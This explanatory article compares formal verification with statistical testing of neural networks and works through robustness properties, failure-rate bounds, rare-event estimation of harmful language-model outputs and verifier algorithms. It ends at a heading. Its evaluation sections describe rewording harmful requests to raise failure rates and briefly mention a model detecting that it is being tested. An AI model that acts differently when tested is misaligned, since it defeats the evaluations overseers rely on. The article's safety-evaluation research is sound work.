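# Formal verification and empirical testing as sources of knowledge about neural network behaviour

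## What does it mean to test a neural network, and what does it mean to prove something about it?

Testing a neural network means running it on a finite number of inputs and drawing conclusions about its behaviour from the outputs. Formally verifying it means using computation either to prove that a precise statement about its behaviour holds for every input in a given set, which is often infinite, or to find an input for which the statement fails.

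Both practices come from ordinary software. In 1949 Alan Turing wrote a short paper proving that a routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. He proved a small lemma about each instruction and then combined the lemmas. Albarghouthi (2021) remarks in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that proofs about programs still follow this style. A year before that paper, Turing had described "unorganized machines", a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. Research on program proofs and research on neural networks then stayed almost entirely separate for about sixty years.

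### The network as a fixed function

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all the weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It outputs one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

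The function has a simple construction. Each unit in a layer takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a complete network with two inputs and two output scores, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use as their running example:

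z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4 and z₄ is 1. The scores are 4 and −9, so the network predicts class 1.

Every number in such a network can be inspected, but it is hard to learn what the network does by reading them, as a programmer reads code. Training only moves the numbers in whatever direction reduces errors on the examples, so nobody has chosen each one for a reason, as a programmer chooses each line. A network of useful size has thousands to billions of these numbers, and the effect of each depends on the others.

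AI models have recently made some progress in interpreting the weights of small networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written directly, weight by weight, to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two AI models translated it back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Trained networks, which use nearly every weight, were harder to interpret. On three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where objects were on the board, but it mostly missed how the game worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude's local arithmetic was accurate, but it relied on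 datasets it already knew to interpret the results. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the class labels, Claude still found which outputs belonged together but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. These are early results from a few runs each, and the ability is improving fast. For now, anyone who wants to know what a trained network does has to run it or prove something about it.

### What a property looks like

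A property is a precise statement about a network's inputs and outputs that is either true or false of that network. Nearly all the properties in this field have one form:

for every x in the set X, ψ(f(x)) holds

X is a set of inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. A specification states, in a formal language, the properties that a system must have. The usual language for neural networks is VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gave it a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning.

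An early and much-used example is an aviation network that receives five measurements of the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and outputs one of five pieces of advice to the pilot. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the nine properties that the network's engineers wrote down: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here X is the set of all measurements that fit this situation, and ψ rules out the "clear of conflict" output.

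Image classifiers are more awkward, because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a cat. Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for such tasks. What people can do is take one image x₀ and require that small changes to it leave the answer alone. This is local robustness, the most-studied property of all:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the highest score in f(x) belongs to the same class as the highest score in f(x₀)

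The number ε is the perturbation radius, and the double bars denote distance, which is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.1 and brightness running from 0 to 1, all the pixels may change at once, each becoming lighter or darker by up to 0.1. A network can be locally robust and still be wrong, for example if it classifies a handwritten 7 and every nearby image as a 1. Kwiatkowska and Zhang rule out this case by including the true label in their definition.

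A property of the form above is quite different from a claim that a network is 99% accurate. A claim about an average or a failure rate depends on a distribution, meaning which photographs the network is given and how often each kind appears, and it can be true even if the network sometimes fails. The property involves no probabilities, and a single exception makes it false.

The small network shows that a claim can hold with probability 1 without holding for every input. Let X be the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and consider the claim that y₁ is strictly greater than y₂. The claim fails at the corner (0, 0), where both scores are zero, but it holds everywhere else in the square. An input drawn uniformly at random from X therefore satisfies it with probability 1.

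Some measures combine the two kinds of claim. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which someone has proved local robustness at a given radius. It is an average over the test inputs, and each proof it counts covers the infinitely many inputs within that radius of a test input.

### Testing, adversarial search and verifiers

People usually test a classifier by running it on a few thousand labelled examples set aside from training and counting the mistakes. On the unit square above, this kind of test could be repeated almost indefinitely without finding the failure. Adversarial search is testing in which an algorithm looks for inputs that make the network fail. It typically starts from some input, works out which small change would move the network most towards a wrong answer, makes that change and repeats. A search that repeatedly adjusts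 the input to shrink the difference between y₁ and y₂, without leaving the square, ends up in the corner and finds the failure.

On larger networks a search can get stuck or stop early, so it is hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, warn that a network which withstands an attack that uses little computation may still be vulnerable to one that uses more. High accuracy under attack could therefore be due to either a strong defence or a weak attack.

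A verifier is a program that carries out formal verification. It takes a network and a property and returns one of three results:

- *Proved*: the property holds for every input in X.
- *Violated*: the property is false, and here is a counterexample, meaning an input in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails.
- *Unknown*: the verifier ran out of time, or its approximations were too coarse to settle the matter.

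A program can reach the first result for infinitely many inputs, but we can prove a claim about the small network by hand. We weaken the earlier claim to "y₁ is at least as large as y₂" and let X be all possible inputs. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are zero or more. Hence y₁, which equals z₃, is zero or more, and y₂, which equals −2z₃ − z₄, is zero or less. The claim therefore holds for every input, including those that nobody will ever try.

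A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. (Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, also require that a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none.) Neither is enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that adversarial search is also complete if "no failure found" is read as "proved". It passes every true property, because there is no failure to find, but it also passes any false property whose counterexamples it misses.

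The scoring of the field's annual competition shows that researchers care more about avoiding wrong results than about always reaching a result. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a verifier earned 10 points for each correct result, whether a proof or a counterexample, and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, but lost 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers generally did not know the true answers in advance, so when two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers then ran through the network.

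### Why one failure outweighs any number of passes

The organisers' rule makes sense because a single failing input refutes a statement about "every" input, but no single passing input can prove it. Anyone can check the refutation by running the network once, although rounding in computer arithmetic can cause trouble for inputs right on the borderline. A network can pass a million tests and still fail on the next input, as it could on the unit square. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They add that finding n failing inputs shows that there are at least n, while security requires some assurance that there are no more than a certain number.

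There are two ways around this. The first is to test every possible input. A network that reads ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible inputs, and running it on all of them proves any property that holds in every case. This quickly becomes impractical for larger inputs. The standard images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey. Within a perturbation radius of 0.1, each pixel can take at least 26 values, so there are more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible images around a single digit.

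The other way is to add a premise that carries the result from the tested inputs to the rest. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and we know that the right answer's lead over its nearest rival cannot change by more than 10 for each unit of change in the input (a limit called a Lipschitz constant). We then test the network at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Every input is within 0.005 of a tested one, so its lead differs from a tested lead by at most 0.05. If all 101 tested leads are larger than 0.05, the network also gives the right answer at every input in between. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method for images that relies on a bound of this type. However, the bound is itself a claim about every input, so it needs a proof, and more tests of the same kind cannot establish it.

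### Two distinctions from philosophy

A verifier's proof is what philosophers call deduction, reasoning in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if every letter in a drawer is from before June, and this letter was in the drawer, then it is from before June. Using results on a test set to predict how a network will behave on next month's inputs is induction, which goes from observed cases to unobserved ones without a guarantee. In the same way, if the bus has come at ten past eight every weekday this year, it will probably come at ten past eight tomorrow.

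The other distinction is about what justifies a belief. Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not rest on observation. For example, one can know without asking anybody that in any group of thirteen people, at least two were born in the same month. Knowledge is empirical, or a posteriori, if its justification rests on observation, as with the claim that most of the thirteen were born in winter.

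Proof can yield empirical knowledge as well as a priori knowledge, because it may rely on an empirical premise, an assumption that only observation of the world can support. In the example of the letter in the drawer, the reasoning was deductive, but somebody had to look in the drawer to establish the first premise, so the conclusion is empirical too.

A proof about a neural network usually concerns the idealised network, the mathematical function computed with exact real numbers. People use the deployed network, which runs with rounded arithmetic on particular software and hardware. It takes observation to know that a given machine behaves as its designers intended, and to know which inputs it will receive, since the network's weights don't determine them. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461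 problems about small networks. In 448 of them the weights alone fixed the answer, as when the task was to find a network's largest output over a box of inputs, and Astra solved every one. In another 742 the answer depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra had not seen, such as photographs of pets, and Astra failed 228 of these. Nearly all its failures involved trained networks, which are harder to analyse anyway, so the missing data may not explain all of them.

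Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge from a verified program can count as a priori. For anyone who has to rely on a network, the more practical questions are what a proof adds to testing and what in the proof still depends on observation.

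## How much can a finite number of tests show?

No number of passed tests can prove that a network never fails when its possible inputs are unlimited, but a long run of passes can show that it fails rarely, and a longer run can show that it fails even more rarely.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. A tester draws n inputs at random from the same source, each independently of the others, and the network passes every test. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is much larger than 1/n, a clean run like this would be a remarkable stroke of luck. A tester who wants 95% confidence therefore rules out every value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

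p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

(The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.)

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.0003, or three failures in every 10,000 inputs. A chatbot that answers 100 million queries a day and fails at this rate will fail about 30,000 times a day. A million clean tests would lower that figure to 300 a day, and 100 million, a full day's traffic, would lower it to 3. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence, or about 4.7 for 95% confidence if the network fails once during the run.

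The network's true failure rate may be far below the bound. A perfect network would pass all 10,000 random tests, but a network that fails on one in every 100,000 inputs probably would too. An adversarial search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because it does not draw its inputs at random.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before large neural networks. The best-known target for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this target reasonable. By their figures, a system that meets it still has about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and every aircraft has many critical systems.

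For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than number of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing, which would take one copy about 340,000 years, or ten thousand copies running in parallel about 34 years.

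In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two shortcuts that engineers had hoped would make such long tests unnecessary.

One shortcut was to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers had already fixed. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on only 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would have less than one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, so it takes longer to find. On the same trend, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite similar data from real systems. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error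 only once in every 5,000 years of running.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. And to check that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to run tests for about as long as they would for a single ultra-reliable program.

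Littlewood and Strigini also asked how far prior knowledge could help. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure should give the software a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of surviving a thousand more, and it would take a billion to give even odds of surviving a billion more. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but their confidence then comes mostly from that opinion. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds of surviving a million more must have more or less believed at the start that the software would last that long.

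A good track record doesn't justify beliefs that strong either. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives the next project a 1 in 12 chance of failing, which is far higher than one in a billion.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the basic message of their original paper but noted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since this depends on how many tests one can run. At the time of the original paper, guidelines for British nuclear power stations set the assumed failure rate of safety software no lower than one in 10,000 demands, however good the software was. About 30,000 failure-free tests are enough to support a claim of that rate.

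Chatbots are in some ways easier to test than aircraft, because a developer can run huge numbers of queries in parallel. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that pace, 3 billion test queries would take little more than a day. But in practice another program has to judge the 3 billion answers, and Littlewood and Strigini expected the doubt to shift to this judging once tests became easy to run. The bound gets only slightly worse if the judging program misses one failure in ten at random, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the program always misses.

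### The two assumptions behind the bound

The bound follows deductively from two main premises, and its derivation is as rigorous as a verifier's proof. The tester must have drawn the inputs independently, and the distribution of test inputs must match the distribution in use. If both premises are true and the network's real failure rate is above 3/n, the rule "test n times and, if nothing fails, report a failure rate of at most 3/n" will mislead the tester at most 5% of the time. But the second premise is empirical, and the test results alone can't establish it.

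Independence fails when the tests resemble one another. Suppose a driving network passes 10,000 test images that are frames from 100 short videos, and the frames within each video are nearly identical. The tester then has closer to 100 independent tests than 10,000, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

Reusing a test set to choose between networks can make the chosen one look more reliable than it is. Imagine that a team trains 100 networks, each of which fails on 0.05% of inputs, and runs them all on the same 10,000 tests. Each network has less than a 1% chance of passing every test, but if they fail on unrelated inputs, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will. The team would naturally choose that network and report a failure rate of at most 0.03%, when the true rate is 0.05%. Grote, Genin and Sullivan warn in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that for this reason a team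 can use a test set only once, after it has settled on a network.

It is harder to ensure that test conditions match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini observed that, even for ordinary software, the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Inputs also change over time. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the virus mutated and many early symptoms lost their value for diagnosis.

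A change of wording can greatly alter how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases that different users might type, with no tricks to get round the model's safety training. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to the original wording was about one in a million. When the request instead asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%.

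A tester who sampled 10,000 answers to the original wording would almost certainly have seen no failures and reported a failure rate of at most 0.03%. That limit would have been correct for the original wording but more than 600 times too low for a user who chose the other one. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but large shifts were common. Even if the true failure rate for the original wording were ten times the estimate, the tester would still have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

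### Is a good test record enough to justify trust?

Philosophers have debated whether success on past inputs can justify relying on a network at all. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls support that comes from past success alone "brute inductive" and argues that it is not enough to justify relying on deep learning. The record of deep learning in general is no help, because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished. A particular network's record on its test set is better evidence, but Duede sees two problems with it. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test set but behave very differently in use. Real-world data are also often fat-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve, so a test set may contain too few of them.

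The argument from fat tails is weak against the zero-failure bound. The bound counts only passes and failures, so it holds for any distribution, fat-tailed or not, as long as the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Fat tails do make it harder to estimate how bad the failures will be, but the bound doesn't address that. The argument from equally good networks is stronger. If two networks have the same test results and one of them fails in use, the user could not have known from the results which one to trust. The tests did not match the conditions of use, and more tests of the same kind would not have fixed that.

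Duede thinks that scientists can still be justified in relying on deep learning, but not by test results alone. Ordinarily they can inspect a model to work out when it will fail, which they mostly can't do with deep networks. Grote and colleagues discuss one response, "computational reliabilism", which adds other safeguards to the test record, such as trials under varied conditions, a history of successful use and the judgement of experts in the field. They worry that this assumes some of what it is supposed to establish, because experts often still disagree about how far to rely on a network in their own field.

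### Estimating failures too rare to observe

When a failure is too rare to turn up in a practical number of tests, the zero-failure bound gives only an upper limit on its rate. Several groups have tried to estimate the actual rate for language models. Most of these models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a single test can miss by giving 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

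Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so they used a method called importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal values, which made harmful answers much more common. Then they sampled k answers from the unsafe version and corrected for the change:

estimate = (1/k) × the sum, over all harmful answers x, of p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method's results generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling, and it used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

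In theory the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability, provided the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can. But a single estimate can still be far off. If the unsafe version hardly ever gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, most runs will include no answers of that kind and their estimates will be too low, while an occasional run will include one and its estimate will be much too high. The comparison with ordinary sampling can't rule this out for the rarest failures, because 10,000 answers provide little information about probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method also relies on another model to decide which answers are harmful.

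Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, does not need an unsafe version of the model. It starts many answers with the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, using the model's internal values to estimate where each is heading. It then copies answers from small groups and drops some from large ones. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, which is split among its copies. If an answer with a share of 1/100 becomes ten copies, each copy gets 1/1,000. The final estimate is the total share of the harmful answers.

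This estimate is provably unbiased however the answers are grouped. Its error shrinks at a known rate as the number of answers grows, which can support approximate error bars for large samples but not a guaranteed bound for a particular run.

The method's efficiency depends heavily on the grouping. In one experiment, a very small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation, with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. One of the better versions of the method gave estimates averaging 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. But the standard deviation between runs was about 2 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run could easily have been badly wrong. This version was about as accurate as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. With random groups, the method did worse than ordinary sampling.

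Answers sampled from the original model remain useful if people change their minds about what counts as a failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues underestimated the new probability by 58%. Most of the weighted ensemble estimates were within 2%, and the worst was off by 14%.

These two methods estimate the risk for one query at a time. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated a failure rate over many different inputs. They studied models that always choose the most likely next word, and estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular word. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

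The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of the cases reach a first threshold, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for six thresholds, the final probability is one in a million, but no step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. At each threshold, the method discards the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The cases are sets of internal values rather than texts, because internal values, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

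Parulekar and Liu tested the new method on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Methods that searched through texts often found nothing and returned zero. The best earlier method that used internal values tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words. The new method was closer on average for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as close for the two-layer model, but it made some large underestimates. The older method scored better when underestimates were heavily penalized. The true values were also uncertain for the rarest words, because they came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a word with a probability of one in a billion would have appeared only about four times.

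The thresholds method is unbiased in its ideal form. But here it draws internal values from a simple distribution fitted to the real ones, so it is guaranteed to be unbiased only for the fitted distribution. A poor fit in the tails caused some of the worst underestimates.

Developers usually want to know something broader: whether any of the millions of queries after release will produce a serious failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a much smaller test. For each test query, they measure the probability p of a harmful output, which is informative even if no harmful output has occurred yet. They then convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. According to a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, the highest scores should often follow a simple pattern:

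log(fraction of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. In a smaller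 experiment with sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

No theorem bounds the error of these forecasts, and Jones and colleagues give no error bars. Some sampling methods have guaranteed bounds, but this one depends on the line staying straight beyond the ten points used to fit it. Like the zero-failure bound, it also requires the test queries to match those in use. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when users' requests change, when attackers adapt to the model, or when the model detects that it is being tested.

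## How does a verifier reach a conclusion about infinitely many inputs?

A verifier does not run the network on every input in the set. It calculates with a whole range of inputs at once, and if the result is too vague to settle the property, it can divide the range and try again. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that y never exceeds 1.5. When x is positive, the first term equals x and the second is zero. When x is negative, the first term is zero and the second equals −x. The network therefore computes |x|, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is true. Nobody could spot such a simplification at a glance in a network with thousands of units, so a verifier needs steps that work on any network of this type.

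### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. Here x is between −1 and 1, and so is −x. The two ReLU outputs are therefore each between 0 and 1, and their sum is between 0 and 2. Since the upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, the result is "unknown".

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the general step. Write m for the midpoints of the ranges that enter a layer and r for half their widths. If the layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, the ranges that come out have

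midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. At a ReLU, the method simply applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. To prove local robustness, it starts with every pixel free to move by ε and checks at the end that the right class's lowest possible score beats every rival's highest possible score. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter result by bounding the difference between the two scores directly, which lets some of the error cancel.

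Interval bounds are sound because the true output always lies inside the calculated range. They are incomplete because they can return "unknown" for a true property, as they did here. They treat the two ReLUs as unrelated, so they allow y to reach 2, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

The error can build up quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split verification across two processors and used interval bounds for some intermediate values to reduce communication. They compared the final bounds with those from a tighter method on three digit classifiers of increasing depth. The bounds were practically the same for the shallowest classifier, but differed by up to 5.6 for the next and up to 792 for the deepest. Training can partly make up for this. Gowal and colleagues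 found that if a network is trained to have good interval bounds, its weights adapt until the bounds are fairly tight.

### Linear relaxation

A better method is to bound each value with a formula in x instead of a fixed number, which preserves the connection between different parts of the network.

Some ReLUs need no approximation. If the number v going into a ReLU is positive throughout the range, the ReLU just passes it on, and if v is negative throughout, the output is zero. The difficult ones are the unstable ReLUs, whose input can have either sign. If v lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

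λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

On a graph, the right-hand side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, and the ReLU lies below it in between. The left-hand side is a line through the origin that never rises above the ReLU.

In the example, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the best possible bound and immediately proves the property.

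Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into a method called CROWN, which works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each unstable ReLU by its upper line where the ReLU contributes with a positive weight, and by its lower line where the weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left:

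y ≤ c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

The largest value of such a formula is easy to calculate. It equals the formula's value at the midpoint of the input range plus, for each input, |aᵢ| times the half-width of that input's range. Other nonlinear functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, need different lines, but the rest of the method is the same.

The choice of λ affects how tight the bound is. CROWN picks a value for each ReLU by a simple rule, and a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the values by gradient ascent, much as an adversarial search adjusts an input. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can loosen the bound but can't make it false. Linear relaxation is therefore sound but incomplete. In the example, the upper line puts ReLU(0) at 0.5 instead of 0, and in larger networks such errors don't always cancel.

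### Branch and bound

Any of these bounds becomes tighter when the range of inputs is smaller. Suppose we use only interval bounds on the example, but split the range at x = 0. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x) is 0 because −x is never positive. So y ≤ 1 on this half, and by the same reasoning y ≤ 1 on the other. The two halves cover every input, so these bounds prove the property.

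This is a small case of branch and bound, a standard method for optimisation problems. For the property y ≤ 1.5, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a piece of the input set that is not yet settled.
2. Calculate an upper bound on y for that piece. If the bound is 1.5 or less, the piece is safe, so discard it.
3. Run the network on some input from the piece. If y is above 1.5, stop and report a counterexample.
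4. Otherwise, split the piece and return the parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property is proved. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that any input will do for step 3, so a verifier can use quick heuristics to find one, including adversarial search. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this scheme, although their designers had described them quite differently.

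A verifier can split the range of an input, or it can split on an unstable ReLU, treating "v is at least zero" and "v is below zero" as separate cases. Splitting on ReLUs must end, because a network has finitely many of them. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, and linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising a linear formula under linear constraints, can find the exact maximum. Branch and bound on ReLUs is therefore sound and complete, but n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

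*Fast and Complete* (2020) describes linear programming as a typical way to bound each piece even before all the ReLUs are fixed. Solving so many linear programs is slow. The current leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, instead includes each split's constraints in the CROWN calculation, so it can bound thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

### A failure that random tests miss

Now add a narrow spike to the network:

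y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + K[ReLU(x − a) − 2ReLU(x − a − δ) + ReLU(x − a − 2δ)]

with a = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and K = 2 × 10⁶. The new part is zero up to x = 0.5. It then climbs to 2 at x = 0.500001, drops back to zero at 0.500002 and stays there, because its three terms cancel. At the top of the spike y is 2.500001, so the property is now false. It fails on a stretch of inputs about 10⁻⁶ wide, in a range of width 2.

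A random test hits this stretch about once in 2 million tries. The chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is

(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)^10,000 ≈ 0.995

The tester would then report, correctly, that the failure rate is at most 0.03%.

Gradient ascent does little better. Everywhere outside the spike, y increases as x moves away from zero, so a search that starts left of zero moves to −1, and one that starts right of the spike moves to 1. Only a search that starts between 0 and 0.5 has to cross the spike. If it moves in steps of 0.01, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the failing stretch. Otherwise it continues to x = 1 and reports a maximum of 1. This kind of search can also fail on real networks. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a small network and an image of a handwritten 8. An attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no misclassified image within a radius of 0.1, but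 an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a 2.

Bounds alone don't settle the spiked network either. Interval propagation gives an upper limit of about 2 million for y, and linear relaxation with the best choice of λ gives about 1.5 million. But one split can be enough. Suppose the verifier splits on the middle ReLU of the spike, which switches on at x = 0.500001. Below that point, this ReLU and the next are both off, and relaxing the other three gives y ≤ x + 2. This bound is largest at x = 0.500001, so the verifier runs the network there. The output is 2.500001, so this input is a counterexample.

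A different first split might take longer, but not much. The five ReLUs switch on or off at only four points: 0, 0.5, 0.500001 and 0.500002. Between these points the network's output is a straight line, so its maximum has to be at one of them or at −1 or 1. Six evaluations are therefore enough to decide whether the property holds, whereas 10,000 random tests almost always miss the failure. The switching points are calculated from the network's weights and constants, which random testing doesn't use, so the six evaluations would still find the spike if it were a thousand times narrower.

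The type of bound still matters after splitting. Between 0.75 and 1, the spike's terms cancel, so y equals x. A linear method gives exact bounds there because every ReLU is stable. Interval propagation does not account for the cancellation and gives an upper bound of 1,000,001.

### Using general-purpose solvers

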